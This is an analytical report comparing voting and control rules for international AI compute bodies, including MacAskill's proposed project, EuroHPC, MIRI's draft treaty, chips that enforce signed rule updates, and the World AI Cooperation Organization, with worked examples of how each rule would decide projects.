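The project would also encrypt the model's weights, if technically feasible, and give each founder part of the key. Existing secret-sharing methods can divide a key among nine holders so that any six can reconstruct it and any five learn nothing from their parts. This would restore the six-of-nine requirement that is missing from the draft treaty, at least for unlocking the model. But the weights must be usable while chips train or run the model, so encryption would protect a stored copy better than one already running in an American data centre.

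Spreading the machines across countries is simpler and probably more robust. If the United States seized everything within its borders, it would get half the chips, and the other host countries could switch off the rest. Half might still be enough if the American machines already held a finished model, so dispersal works best before the project has built the model its members fear losing.

These measures make it harder for the United States to ignore its allies on the most serious questions. The United States can still decide which ordinary projects run, and none of the measures helps the allies get a project approved.

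### Whether allies should accept a majority holder

MacAskill defends the proposal mainly by arguing that it is feasible. The United States leads in AI, and he thinks it would not join a project that gave it less influence. He thinks the most likely alternative is American domination anyway, through either a government project or private companies. He also values letting one member make routine decisions because it is faster. He calls the founding group unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

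If the United States would otherwise build AGI alone, its allies have a good reason to join, because even a small say over when to deploy a model is better than none. That reason is weaker if the allies could build competitive programmes of their own, because joining would mean giving those up for a minority of the votes.

The allies also have more to bargain with than they did in 1964, when the United States could build satellites without them. It now depends on Dutch machines to make advanced chips. MacAskill suggests that the other founders form a coalition before they negotiate, as the Europeans did, and lists threats they could make, including withholding chipmaking equipment. The allies may not have to accept 52 percent if those threats are believable, but otherwise they may find it hard to win even the kill switches.

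Military use is a further difficulty. Forethought acknowledges in its 2025 study that AGI would matter far more to armies than communications satellites did, which could make the United States less willing to share it. Some critics think a project involving several governments could not keep the technology from spreading, and would reject it for that reason alone. Supporters reply that some spread might be useful because it would keep power from concentrating, and that only the founders need full technical access.

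MacAskill is unsure whether any international project is desirable. He worries that one would be more bureaucratic than well-regulated private companies and would concentrate more power in one organization. He has become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to make AI systems do what people want.

The promise to renegotiate is the hardest part of Intelsat to copy. MacAskill's draft calls for permanent terms within five years after AGI is developed, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. Intelsat's other members gained by waiting because the American lead was shrinking and the United States wanted goodwill during the Cold War. A country that controlled most of the first AGI project might have a much larger lead five years later. Forethought's study acknowledges that the United States would then be less willing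 to give up influence, and under the draft treaty it could block any amendment. Allies that wanted a 40 percent limit would do better to write it into the first treaty, with a fixed starting date, while the United States still needed their signatures.

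## EuroHPC: a multinational body that already allocates AI compute

The EU founded the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) in 2018 to buy supercomputers jointly with European governments. It is the closest existing thing to an international compute pool. Unlike Intelsat, which tied votes to use, EuroHPC ties computing time to payment, and payment determines votes on only a few questions.

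The Council of the European Union set EuroHPC's rules in *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021). The members are the EU, its 27 member states, Iceland and Norway. The regulation also lists Montenegro, North Macedonia, Switzerland and Turkey as members, provided they take part in one of the EU programmes that fund EuroHPC. Other countries in those programmes can apply to join, as Britain did in 2024. Industry associations can also join, but they have no votes.

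EuroHPC's machines include JUPITER in Germany, which is among the ten most powerful supercomputers in the world, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Some of the machines are the core of "AI factories", centres that offer AI developers computing time and technical help. There are 19 AI factories, according to Verdict. EuroHPC now wants to support much larger "gigafactories". JUPITER has roughly the capacity of 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) require a full-scale gigafactory to have at least 75,000.

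### Half the votes for the Union

EuroHPC's governing board has one representative from each participating state and one from the European Commission, the EU's executive, which votes for the Union. The board tries to reach consensus. If it has to vote, the Union has 50 percent of the votes and cannot split them. No decision can pass without the Union, so it has a veto on everything, but every decision also needs support from the states. The division of the states' half depends on the task:

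| Task | Who shares the states' 50% | What a decision needs besides the Union |
|---|---|---|
| General rules, including access conditions for supercomputers and AI factories | All participating states, equally | At least half of the states |
| Choosing sites for supercomputers, selecting gigafactories, and setting conditions for the Union's time on gigafactories | EU states only | 55% of EU states, with 65% of their population |
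| Buying or disposing of a particular machine, and decisions about a gigafactory's public governance body | States that pay for that facility, by payment | Enough votes to reach 75% of the total |
| Research and training programmes | All participating states equally, then EU states only | 55% of all states, then the same double majority of EU states |

Absent members count in the total, so staying away has the same effect as voting no, unlike in the General Assembly.

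If all 33 states in the regulation took part, the Union would have 33 times a state's voting weight but only about seven times its Banzhaf power, which is the chance that a member's vote decides the result when every member is equally likely to vote yes or no. Each state would have about 1.5 percent of the votes on general rules, and at least 17 states would have to agree with the Union. The Union's vote would decide the result whenever at least 17 states voted yes, which would happen half the time. A state's vote would decide it only when the Union and exactly 16 of the other 32 states voted yes, which would happen about 7 percent of the time.

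No government controls the Union's half of the votes, because the Commission is supposed to act independently of the EU states. A worldwide body would have no comparable institution. Its founders could give half the votes to the secretariat, but few states would trust international staff with a veto on everything. Giving that half to a great power instead would resemble Intelsat's early rules, under which the United States could block important decisions but not pass them alone.

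The Commission also has influence outside the votes. It proposes the candidates for executive director, the head of EuroHPC's staff, and can put one of its own officials in the post while it is vacant. At the Union's request, the director must give direct access to the machines in emergencies and in cases that the Union considers essential for its security and defence. The board sets the conditions for this access but doesn't have to approve the project, so the Union can get such projects onto the machines even though it can't pass a decision alone.

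### What members outside the EU can vote on

Norway's vote counts as much as Germany's on access conditions for the supercomputers, but Norway has no vote on where EuroHPC puts its next supercomputer or which gigafactories it supports. Norway votes on research programmes only in the first of two rounds, where it can help block a proposal. If it pays towards a machine, it gets a share of the votes on that machine's tenders.

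The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) added gigafactories to EuroHPC's tasks in January 2026. The board sets access conditions for the older machines by equal votes, with non-EU members taking part. For gigafactories, it sets the conditions for the Union's computing time by a double majority of EU states and their populations. Large EU states therefore gained influence over the most powerful facilities, while all members kept their equal votes on the existing ones. In a worldwide pool, a great power could similarly accept equal votes at first, then insist on a different rule when the members wanted to build something bigger.

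EuroHPC's board can't change the regulation. It can ask the Commission to propose an amendment, but the Council of the European Union adopts amendments, and only EU states vote there. The January amendment also removed a sentence saying that use of the supercomputers should focus on civilian applications. Non-EU members help govern these machines but had no vote on the change, which made military projects easier to justify.

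### The smallest groups that can block a site

To choose a site or a gigafactory, the board needs the Union and at least 15 of the 27 EU states, and those states must have at least 65 percent of the EU's population. States can therefore block a choice in two ways. Any 13 of them are enough, however small they are, and so are fewer states if they have more than 35 percent of the population. Approximate current populations give these results:

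| Group voting no | Share of EU population | Can it block? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and France | 34% | No |
| Germany, France and Austria | 36% | Yes |
| France, Italy and Spain | 39% | Yes |
| France, Spain and Poland | 34% | No |
| The 13 smallest states | 10% | Yes, by number of states |

The smallest blocking minority is three states, since the two most populous together fall just short. The Council of the European Union uses the same percentages for most of its votes, but it also requires a blocking minority to have at least four members, which EuroHPC's rules do not. Germany, France and Austria could therefore stop the board from choosing a gigafactory, but could not stop the Council from adopting an ordinary law.

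No single EU state has a veto under this rule, and it gives small states protection that a simple population count would not. Under the same rule in a worldwide compute body, however, India and China could block nearly anything with one small partner, because together they have about 35 percent of the world's people. The United States has about 4 percent and would need many more allies, even though it owns most of the chips. The Global Environment Facility's double majority counts contributions instead of people, which would suit the United States much better.

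### One machine and four payers

The rule that weights votes by contribution applies to decisions about individual facilities. For a supercomputer, it covers launching a call for tenders, approving the winning tender, and later transferring, selling or decommissioning the machine. The states together hold 50 percent of the votes, and each contributing state's share of that 50 percent depends on what it has committed to the machine, in money or in kind. A decision needs 75 percent of all votes.

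Suppose the Union has 50 votes on one machine, and states X, Y and Z have 30, 15 and 5. The Union and X reach 80 together. The Union, Y and Z reach only 70, and the three states without the Union have only 50. Every winning coalition therefore contains the Union and X, and the votes of Y and Z never change the result. If X paid a little less and the others a little more, all three states would have the same power:

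| Votes of the Union, X, Y and Z | States that must join the Union | Banzhaf shares |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 15, 5 | X | 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% |
| 50, 24, 16, 10 | Any two | 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% |

A state that pays more than half of the states' total contribution can veto any decision, and can pass any decision with the Union's support. A state that pays slightly less than half needs an ally to do either. If only one state hosts and pays for a machine, it holds all 50 of the states' votes, so it and the Union must agree on every decision.

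Y would gain a lot by persuading X to let it pay slightly more, and X has a good reason to refuse. The founders of a compute body could avoid this dispute by limiting any one state to half of the states' votes, however much it paid. X would then have 25 of the states' 50 votes. It could still pass a decision with the Union, but so could Y and Z together.

### Computing time in proportion to payment

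Y and Z still receive computing time for their money. The Union pays up to half the cost of a top supercomputer, or up to 35 percent of the cost of a mid-range one, and receives the same share of the computing time. The hosting states divide the rest among themselves. If they divide it in proportion to what each paid, Y gets 150 of every 1,000 hours and Z gets 50, and the board cannot vote to give those hours to someone else's project.

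The board's access conditions apply only to the Union's share, so far less depends on each vote than in a pool where members vote on every hour of compute. A great power with 70 percent of the world's chips might accept similar terms, keeping most of its hours and putting the rest into a common share that the members allocate. It would have little reason to withdraw, though this would leave the other members little to decide. Such a rule would also not work as a cap on training, since the owner could train whatever it liked on its own hours.

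Each state also has a narrow veto when EuroHPC funds research projects. It can refuse, on grounds of national strategy, to let its own contribution go to applicants on its territory, but it can't stop other states from funding their own researchers. This power is much weaker than the holds the United States placed on Iraq's import contracts, which stopped purchases that Iraq was paying for.

A state that already hosts a large or mid-range EuroHPC supercomputer must wait at least five years after its selection before bidding for another. This rule spreads the machines among more states. Without it, the richest states could keep winning, since bidders must show that their governments will cover the costs the EU doesn't.

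### How a project gets computing time

EuroHPC allocates most of the Union's share through open calls. Researchers and companies apply, and independent experts review the applications. The board defines the review process and the general conditions, and the executive director monitors how the time is allocated. The regulation doesn't require the board to approve each research project, so a state that opposes a particular project can't vote to block it. The state has to influence the criteria in advance or persuade the board to treat some kinds of project differently.

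The regulation sorts users of the Union's time into several categories:

| Type of use | Price | How the project gets time |
|---|---|---|
| Public-sector users | Free | Expert review, as a rule |
| EU-funded industrial research, and innovation by small and medium-sized firms | Free | Expert review, as a rule |
| Commercial use | Market price | The board allocates up to 20% of the Union's time |
| Projects of strategic importance to the Union | Set by special rules | Special rules that the board adopts |
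| Emergencies, security and defence | Set by the access conditions | Direct access at the Union's request |

On a machine where the Union has 500 of every 1,000 hours, commercial users can get at most 100. The board has more discretion over the strategic category. If a bloc can get a type of project classified as strategic, its applicants may no longer have to compete for time under the usual review. A simple majority of states, together with the Union, can write those rules for the existing supercomputers.

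The 2026 amendment adds an EU-wide competition in which EuroHPC would select larger AI projects. For these projects, the Union can give some of its computing time free to European developers of open-frontier AI models, which are advanced models made widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses. EU states can add computing time of their own, but it does not count as a contribution and so brings them no extra votes.

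Expert review makes it harder for a government to trade votes for projects, but the criteria are still partly political. One criterion for gigafactories is how much a bid contributes to Europe's strategic autonomy. An expert can't judge that without taking a view on foreign policy, such as whether Europe should depend on an American cloud company.

Bias would be hard to see in individual decisions, so the board has to monitor how much of the Union's computing time goes to each state and each type of user. Hosts must also send the board an audit report and usage data every year. For the existing machines, the board can change the time available to different categories or offer more help to users who lack the skills to apply. An uneven distribution of hours doesn't prove bias by itself, because countries with more AI researchers submit more applications. A better test would compare the outcomes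 of applications that different reviewers, unaware of the applicants' nationality, consider equally good.

### A small public share and a wide veto

Companies will own and run most of each gigafactory. Under the 2026 amendment, the Union can pay for up to 17 percent of the computing infrastructure or buy computing time of the same value in advance. One or more states must at least match the Union's contribution. EuroHPC JU said in answers published before the call for bids that national contributions are also capped at 17 percent. The Union and the states each receive computing time in proportion to what they pay.

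For example, if the chips, networks and other computing equipment cost €2 billion, the Union and the host state could each pay €340 million. Each would then get 170 of every 1,000 hours of computing time. The companies would pay the remaining €1.32 billion and the running costs, and could sell the other 660 hours. The board's access conditions would apply to the Union's 170 hours.

*The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece by the digital-policy organisation Open Future, describes the public money as guaranteed demand for the companies. The tender documents call the public authorities an "anchor customer" whose purchases reduce the risk for investors. They also allow large foreign cloud companies to buy capacity and control the services they provide with it, so European ownership of the site doesn't guarantee that European developers get most of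 the chips.

However, public authorities have one power that covers the whole facility. Each gigafactory must have a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the states that help fund the gigafactory. The operator needs this body's approval before agreeing to give access to users from outside participating countries, if the agreement might raise concerns about the Union's security, autonomy or strategic interests. Under the tender documents, this screening covers all of the facility's capacity, including the part that a cloud company buys and resells. If the Union and the host together paid for a third of the machine, they would therefore still have a say over sensitive foreign users on the rest.

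Refusal is the default, because a sensitive agreement can't go ahead until the body approves it. The amendment leaves the body's working arrangements to each gigafactory's contract. EuroHPC's board uses the 75 percent rule for its own decisions about these bodies. If the contract copied that rule and only one state paid, either the Union or that state could refuse a foreign developer alone.

The weak point is that the operator screens agreements to decide which are sensitive. It makes money from selling access, so it has a reason to decide that a customer raises no concerns. The public body monitors who uses the facility and can suggest further checks. The Security Council had a similar problem over which questions the veto covered, and its permanent members settled it in their own favour. A compute body could rely less on the operator by agreeing in advance on a list of what needs approval,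 as the Security Council did for Iraq's imports.

EuroHPC's screening is the most useful precedent for a worldwide cap because it extends to machines that governments did not pay for. Votes on the Union's share of computing time cannot control what a gigafactory trains, because that share is too small. EuroHPC uses screening to protect the EU from outsiders. A cap would have to apply the same scrutiny to members' own companies, which governments would find much harder to accept.

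### Which states get a gigafactory

EuroHPC plans to support up to seven gigafactories, four medium-sized and three large. The EU would contribute €1 billion in total to their first phase, and up to €4 billion more if its next budget provides the money. States must at least match these amounts, and EuroHPC expects more than €20 billion from private investors (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

The competition is likely to be fierce, since an earlier call for expressions of interest drew 76 proposals from 16 countries, according to Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects*. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, hinted that countries with AI factories might get priority. The Commission casts the Union's votes, so its preferences matter more than any state's.

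An independent panel of experts and a financial institution evaluate the bids on technical quality, likely impact and finances. The board then approves a ranked list by the double majority. EuroHPC nevertheless says in its answers that states "will not have any role in the evaluation and selection process". It connects this to a principle of EU subsidy law. If governments chose the winners themselves, their payments would look more like national subsidies, which EU law restricts. Under the voting rules, 13 states could reject the experts' list, but they would probably need a reason that didn't look like favouritism towards their own companies.

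Governments can influence the choice more directly through funding. A gigafactory can only go to an EU state that has agreed to help pay for it. Agence Europe lists 18 that signed the joint purchasing agreement, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland. The regulation still lets the other nine, including the Netherlands, Belgium and Austria, vote on the selection, but they have only about 15 percent of the EU's population and can't block it without help. Together with the Union, the 18 signatories have enough votes to approve any list.

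To pass, a list still needs votes from states that wouldn't get a gigafactory. If the seven winners were in seven different countries, at least eight other states would have to vote for the list. They have a reason to do so, because the rules also let states without a gigafactory buy time on the winning ones. Bids can also include sites in several countries, which increases the number of governments that benefit.

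*Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes one such bid, from Nokia and four other companies, which would link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. Those four states have about 4 percent of the EU's population but could supply more than a quarter of the 15 states needed for a decision. If only one site is full-scale, the tender documents generally divide the Union's money between sites in proportion to their number of chips. A site with 40,000 chips would get four fifths of the money, and one with 10,000 would get a fifth. A country could therefore get some of the money by hosting a small site, without having to win a whole gigafactory.

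Companies originally had until 12 November 2026 to submit their bids. The deadline was later extended. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), bids for the large gigafactories were due on 3 December, and bids for the medium-sized ones are due on 4 February 2027. EuroHPC gave the medium-sized bids longer so that states could complete their budget procedures and commit their money. It had planned to choose the winners in early 2027, and each should start operating within 18 months of signing its contract. By November 2026, some states had not decided how much they would pay, although the states had settled the voting rule in January.

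## Voting rules drafted for AI since 2025

No body like the European Commission holds the balance between the United States and China, and two designs from 2025 try to work without one. One gives each country a veto over an international technical staff. The other would have AI chips reject any rule that too few states had signed. In July 2026, 29 states founded an AI organization in Shanghai, but the official announcements do not include its voting rule.

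### A council of two

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organization, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft treaty would stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until they could do so safely. Any state could join, but only members of the Executive Council would vote, and its first members would be the United States and China.

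The council appoints a director-general to run the treaty's expert staff, the Coalition Technical Body. Every council member must agree to the council's own decisions, such as the budget. The technical body can change limits and definitions unless a council member vetoes the change. The council can amend the treaty by consensus. Other states can suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote.

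The drafters say they modelled the council on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, though that board is much larger and none of its members has a veto. They argue that a small council can change the rules faster. Each new member would add another veto. If each member voted by coin toss, a council of two would approve a quarter of proposals, and a council of five would approve one in 32. Admitting a third member would require an amendment, so the United States and China could each keep the other's allies out.

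States outside the council would have little leverage. Only treaty members could own large clusters of AI chips, so a state that refused to join would lose access to them. A state that left would have to give a year's notice and then hand over or disable its clusters, so the right to withdraw would give weak states little protection.

The council would also have power over its allies' industries. For example, a Dutch company could sell chipmaking machines to South Korea only if both the United States and China agreed. Taiwan, despite its chip industry, would have no vote and would follow the rules through a separate arrangement, as it does with nuclear inspections.

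### Whether a veto tightens or loosens the limits

The draft requires written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the data centre for training runs between its two thresholds, 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Either inspector can demand changes before approving. A Brazilian university training a medium-sized model would need both approvals, even if every other state supported its project.

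The technical body can make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests. An exception can allow a run above 10^24 FLOP, which the draft otherwise bans, or make approval of a smaller one the normal outcome. Any council member can veto it. Whether a veto tightens or loosens the limits depends on the decision:

| Decision | If the United States or China blocks it | Effect |
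|---|---|---|
| Approving a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The run can't start | Tighter |
| Making an exception for a safe use | The ordinary limits apply | Tighter |
| Withdrawing an exception | The exception continues | Looser |
| Pausing a run that shows worrying behaviour | The run continues | Looser |
| Selling chipmaking machines to another member | The sale can't go ahead | Tighter |
| Limiting yearly chip production | Production has no limit | Looser |

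The draft lets council members veto the technical body's decisions and does not exempt safety orders, so the veto apparently covers orders to pause a run. That is a serious weakness in a treaty meant to prevent dangerous training. The United States could let a run start with China's approval and then veto an order to pause it.

Vetoes also favour whoever gets an exception first. Suppose American companies get one for self-driving cars, and their training methods later turn out to improve general-purpose models too. The United States could then veto any attempt by the technical body to withdraw the exception. The drafters could prevent this by giving each exception an end date, so that keeping it would require a new decision.

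### Emergency limits that last thirty days

If waiting would pose a security risk, the director-general can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. A change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Each council member has a veto, so either the United States or China can restore the old limit by refusing approval.

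The lapse would matter less for medium-sized runs. If the director-general lowered the ban from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP and the United States refused to extend the change, Chinese inspectors could still reject every American run above 10^23. The veto would loosen the limits more for small runs, which need no approval. The director-general might lower the approval threshold from 10^22 to 10^21 FLOP if researchers found a way to train dangerous models with very little compute. Once that order lapsed, anyone with 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in about a week.

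Nothing in the draft stops the director-general from reissuing the same order every 30 days. The council can dismiss the director-general only by consensus, so a great power that liked the tighter limit could block the dismissal. The other great power could refuse to reappoint the director-general after four years. The two would probably also disagree about whether their general veto applied during the first 30 days.

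The drafters present consensus as protection against short-term pressure to relax the rules, but it also protects limits that have become too loose. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP in two years could produce a model as capable as one that takes nine times as much compute today. A state that wanted looser limits could veto every reduction and wait. The draft bans research into more efficient training to slow this process, so how quickly fixed limits become too loose depends largely on whether that ban works.

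### Inspections and force

A surprise inspection of a suspected site also needs the council's consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. The draft models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. The draft partly makes up for this veto by letting both powers gather their own intelligence and giving them all the information the technical body collects.

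The most drastic measure requires no vote. A member with credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty may sabotage that state's computers or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. The council reviews the action afterwards but can't condemn it without consensus, so the United States or China could block a ruling against itself. A great power could therefore stop some projects by force after failing to stop them by vote, while a state with a weak military would have only the treaty's procedures.

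### Chips that enforce the vote

In most international bodies, a state that loses a vote can still ignore the result on its own computers. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of three reports on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", describes chips that would make this much harder. Each AI chip would share a tamper-resistant case with a second processor that checked its work against a set of rules. For example, the chip might block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety tests.

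States would vote by adding digital signatures to an update of the rules, and the second processor would reject any update without enough valid signatures. These votes would mostly set general rules rather than decide on individual projects. A chip can measure the size of a training run, but it can't easily determine how people will use the finished model.

In the version Aarne and Petrie consider simplest, a chip accepts an update only if every approver on a short list, probably major states or blocs, has signed it. Any approver can therefore block a new rule. A longer list makes the system harder to abuse, but it also makes it harder to respond to a new danger, because restrictions can be only as strict as the least worried approver will accept. Factories would install the approvers' keys when they assembled the chips, so a state left off the original list might have difficulty joining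 later.

Smaller states could share a place on the list, but they would then need their own voting rule. If 60 states shared one place and needed two thirds of the group to sign an update, any 21 of them could block a rule for the whole world.

### How many votes it takes to block a rule

Alternatively, an update could need k of n votes. States could hold different numbers of votes, and Aarne and Petrie think some large companies might have enough leverage to get votes too. They say that n − k votes are needed to block an update, but the correct number is n − k + 1. If an update needs 75 of 100 votes, a state with 25 can't block it by refusing to sign, because the other 75 are enough. Blocking it would take 26 votes.

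That one vote can decide whether a great power has a veto. Suppose the United States has 40 votes, China has 25, and 35 other states have one each:

| Votes needed to pass | Votes needed to block | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 34 | The United States alone, China with nine others, or 34 of the others |
| 75 | 26 | The United States alone, China with one other, or 26 of the others |
| 76 | 25 | The United States alone, China alone, or 25 of the others |
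| 100 | 1 | Any state |

At a threshold of 75, China would need only one small ally, which it could probably find. But it would have to keep that ally's support in every vote, and the United States would have a strong reason to offer the ally something better.

### A majority that slows one state's chips

Aarne and Petrie warn that a majority could use the rules against a state without a veto. The majority could slow down a type of chip or AI model that mainly that state uses, perhaps because of a political dispute or to force a leading developer to share its technology. In the example with a threshold of 67, the United States and 27 small states could pass a rule that slows a chip design only Chinese companies use, without mentioning China. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to demand enough votes to block updates alone, which would in effect make them approvers.

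They also give a reason states might accept the risk. The power to restrain one state could stop a country with a large lead in AI from dominating the rest. A state that didn't know whether it would be the leader might want that protection.

How convincing this argument is depends on how likely a state is to become the target. Suppose being slowed down would hurt a state four times as much as the power to slow down another leader would help it. That state should accept the rule only if its chance of becoming the target is below one in five. Japan or Brazil might reasonably put its chance lower than that, but the United States could hardly do so, given its large lead in chips. The argument would have been easier to make before anyone knew which countries would lead, and it gives middle-sized states a better reason to accept majority voting than it gives either great power.

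Other safeguards could make majority voting less risky, but each has a drawback. The chips could reject future rules that single out a state, though programmers would struggle to define such rules precisely. The chips could also always allow a small amount of computing and any task that states had already approved, which would protect ordinary users but not a country's largest training runs. Owners could be free to decline updates, so that no majority could impose a new restriction on them, but the body could not then tighten its rules when a new danger appeared.

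### What happens when the rules expire

Aarne and Petrie would have each update expire after a set time, such as three months, so that owners have to install new rules. If the approvers couldn't agree on a replacement, the chips would lock. A failed vote under the draft treaty usually leaves the existing limits in place, but under this proposal it could shut down AI chips worldwide. One approver could demand almost anything in return for its signature, especially if it had secretly found a way to keep its own chips running.

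Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting some of the approvers extend the current rules. The number of signatures an extension needs would determine how much power a refusal gives. With three approvers, there are three possibilities:

| Signatures needed for an extension | Who can force a shutdown by refusing | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One | Only all three together | One approver secretly extends looser old rules for its own chips |
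| Two | Any two | Two approvers make demands of the third |
| Three | Any one | One approver makes demands of everyone |

If one signature is enough, a state that prefers the current rules can veto every change and keep extending those rules. If all three must sign, a state that wants stricter rules can threaten to let the chips lock unless the others agree. The number of signatures needed to keep the chips running is therefore more important than the number of votes needed to pass a new rule, and founders who argued only about votes could overlook it. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome a veto over the whole industry because they believe AI development should need the consent of everyone it could endanger. Aarne and Petrie think such a veto would be more practical if it covered chips used for research but not those running existing services.

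The chips could also require an operating licence, which would bring the system closer to deciding on individual projects. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough. In their notation, k, the number of signatures required, would be 1, so a project would be blocked only if all n states refused to sign. Each major state could therefore protect its own companies and its allies, much as two investors can save a recommended mining plan at the Seabed Authority. This rule would prevent political refusals but would enforce a cap poorly, because a single lenient state could license everyone.

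A state with its own chip factories could still leave by making chips without the second processor, though this would take time and others might notice. A state might also find a flaw that frees its own chips while its rivals' stay locked, which is more worrying. Partly for that reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement would probably be more stable if the chips only provided proof of what they were doing and governments handled enforcement. States could then respond at once when someone broke the rules, but a state that lost a vote could ignore the result.

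### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Analysts described it as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks such as the G7.

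Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July (CCTV News, *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*, 2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that the organization had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). China was still working to get the organization running and wanted it to focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries.

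China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organization, headquartered in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), an announcement from a regional communications body, lists the organization's main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. It also lists wider access to AI technologies and services as an aim. Neither announcement describes the organization's organs, voting rule or funding, or mentions shared compute. The organization's membership and location are not enough to show how much control China would have over its decisions.

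### Calls for a global body

In May 2026 OpenAI supported the idea of a US-led global AI body that would include China. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported. Neither proposal appears to have specified who would vote or what majority a decision would need.

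American leadership could mean a veto over major changes, as at the IMF, or the power to decide routine questions alone, as in Intelsat's first years and MacAskill's AI project. China might accept the first but not the second. Independent oversight similarly leaves open who would appoint the overseers. The United States and China struggled to appoint overseers for Iraq's oil sales.

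## The same four projects under each rule

This section compares the rules using an invented body with ten members. They contribute these shares of its computing time: A 35 percent, B 20, C and D 10 each, E, F and G 5 each, H 4, and I and J 3 each. A and B are rivals, and E to J are small states. Four AI projects apply for time, and every member votes yes or no on each.

| Project | Who votes yes | States in favour | Contributions in favour |
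|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cyber-defence model | A, C and D | 3 | 55% |
| 2. Translation model | E to J | 6 | 25% |
| 3. Chip-design model | Everyone but B | 9 | 80% |
| 4. Open model, free for anyone to download | Everyone but A | 9 | 65% |

The results differ widely:

| Rule | 1. Cyber-defence | 2. Translation | 3. Chip design | 4. Open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per state, six needed | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
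| Votes by contribution, more than 50% needed | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Votes by contribution, 70% needed | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Six votes needed, vetoes for A and B | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 60% of states and 60% of contributions | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Three chambers, reversed vote, experts in favour | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| No vote, hours split by contribution | Backers get 55% of hours | Backers get 25% | Backers get 80% | Backers get 65% |

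With one vote per state, the six small states have a majority. They can approve their translation model even if the other four members, which contribute three quarters of the computing time, oppose it. The cyber-defence model gets only three votes, although its supporters contribute more than half of the computing time.

If votes follow contributions and a project needs more than half of them, the cyber-defence and open models pass and the translation model fails. A objects to the open model but can't block anything alone at this threshold, because the others have 65 percent of the votes. A can't pass anything alone either, and its cyber-defence model needs votes from both C and D because A and one of them have only 45 percent.

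A 70 percent threshold gives A a veto, because the other nine members together hold only 65 percent of the vote. B, with 20 percent, has no veto. The chip-design model and the open model each have nine supporters and one opponent, but only the chip-design model passes, because B opposes it and A opposes the open model. The cyber-defence model falls 15 points short. A could make up the difference by winning over either B or E, F and G together.

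Named vetoes for both rivals stop all four projects. B vetoes the cyber-defence and chip-design models, A vetoes the open model, and both vote against the translation model. If vetoes work as they do in the Security Council, A and B can abstain without blocking a project. If both abstained on the translation model, it would pass with exactly six votes. The cyber-defence model would still fail if B abstained, because it has only three supporters.

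Under the double majority, A has no veto, but it needs only one middle-sized ally to block a project. The open model passes with 65 percent of contributions. If C changed sides, the project would have 55 percent and fail, even though eight of the ten states would still support it.

The chambers in the example are A and B, C and D, and the six small states. As at the Seabed Authority, a project that the experts recommend goes ahead unless two thirds of the members vote to reject it, including a majority in every chamber. Seven members oppose the cyber-defence model, which is just enough for two thirds. But A and B split evenly, and C and D both support it, so it goes ahead. Any one of A, B, C or D could prevent the rejection of a recommended project by supporting it, while it would take three of the small states to do the same. Without a recommendation, a project needs seven votes and no chamber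 majority against it, and only the chip-design and open models pass.

Splitting the hours avoids a vote on each project. If the pool has 1,000 hours, the backers of the cyber-defence model have 550 between them and the backers of the translation model have 250. Each group can run its project if its hours are enough. But A, C and D also support the chip-design model, and they can't use the same hours twice.

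### If A contributes more, or the small states sell their votes

Suppose A's share rises to 51 percent and the others' shares shrink in proportion. If the others' contributions stayed the same, A would have to nearly double its own.

Now suppose instead that A stays at 35 percent but the small states sell their votes as a bloc. They keep supporting their own translation model, and on the other projects they vote as the buyer wants. These projects would pass:

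| Rule | Original votes | A contributes 51% | A hires the small states | B hires the small states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
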